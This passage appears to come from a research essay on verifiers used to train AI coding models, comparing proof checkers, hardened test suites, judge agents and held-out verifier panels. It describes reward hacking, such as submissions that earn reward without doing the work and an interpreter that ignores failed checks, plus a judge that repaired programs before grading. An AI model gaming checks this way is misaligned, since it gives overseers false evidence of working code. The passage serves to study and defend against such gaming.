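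Formal checking is a stronger objection. The team cites Rice's theorem, which rules out an algorithm that can check every program against its specification, but a proof checker doesn't have to do that. The model must supply a proof, and the checker rejects any program without a valid one. It will reject correct programs that the model can't prove correct, but if the checker is sound, a more capable model can't make it accept an invalid proof.

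*Maestro Order* (2026) claims more generally that when a check works by executing a specification, the rate at which it accepts errors depends on the specification and not on how strongly a model is optimized to pass. This is true if the specification is complete. An ordinary test suite determines which wrong programs can pass, but training can still raise the rate by making the model write those programs more often.

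A proof checker can stay unchanged as long as the formal statement matches what its author meant. When a model writes the statement, it may not match the intended meaning. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates answers into formal statements and tries to prove them, and about 15% of the answers it approves are wrong. The Qwen team's argument is more convincing for most software, because nobody has a complete formal statement of what the software should do.

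The practical alternative is to harden the verifier repeatedly. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a set of long programming tasks, tested its own verifiers with submissions designed to earn the reward without doing the work. The verifiers also guard against less obvious shortcuts. For example, an interpreter for the Lua language could ignore every failed check in a test program and appear to run it successfully, so some of the test programs are supposed to stop with an error.

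Hardening a verifier can be slow, and adding rules doesn't always help. *Veritas* (2026), which describes a system that writes verifiers, reports keeping only four of the changes tried in 32 rounds, and two of those affected only benchmarks outside the main evaluation. A change was kept only if it brought the verifiers closer to the benchmarks' official verdicts, so the process can't correct mistakes in those verdicts.

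The Qwen team had a similar experience with an agent that judged whole software projects. Four rounds of instructions raised the rate at which it picked the best solution from 57.9% to 67.4%. One problem they addressed was that the judge sometimes repaired a program before grading it. A fifth round with more detailed rules lowered the rate to 59.6%.

To check whether hardening has worked, a developer needs scores from a verifier that wasn't used in training. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, recommends scoring each version of a policy twice, once with the training verifier and once with a panel of verifiers not used in training. A policy that has learned only to satisfy the training verifier should score poorly with the panel. This works only if the panel doesn't make the same errors as the training verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that the errors of nine leading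 language-model judges overlapped so much that together they were worth only about two independent votes.
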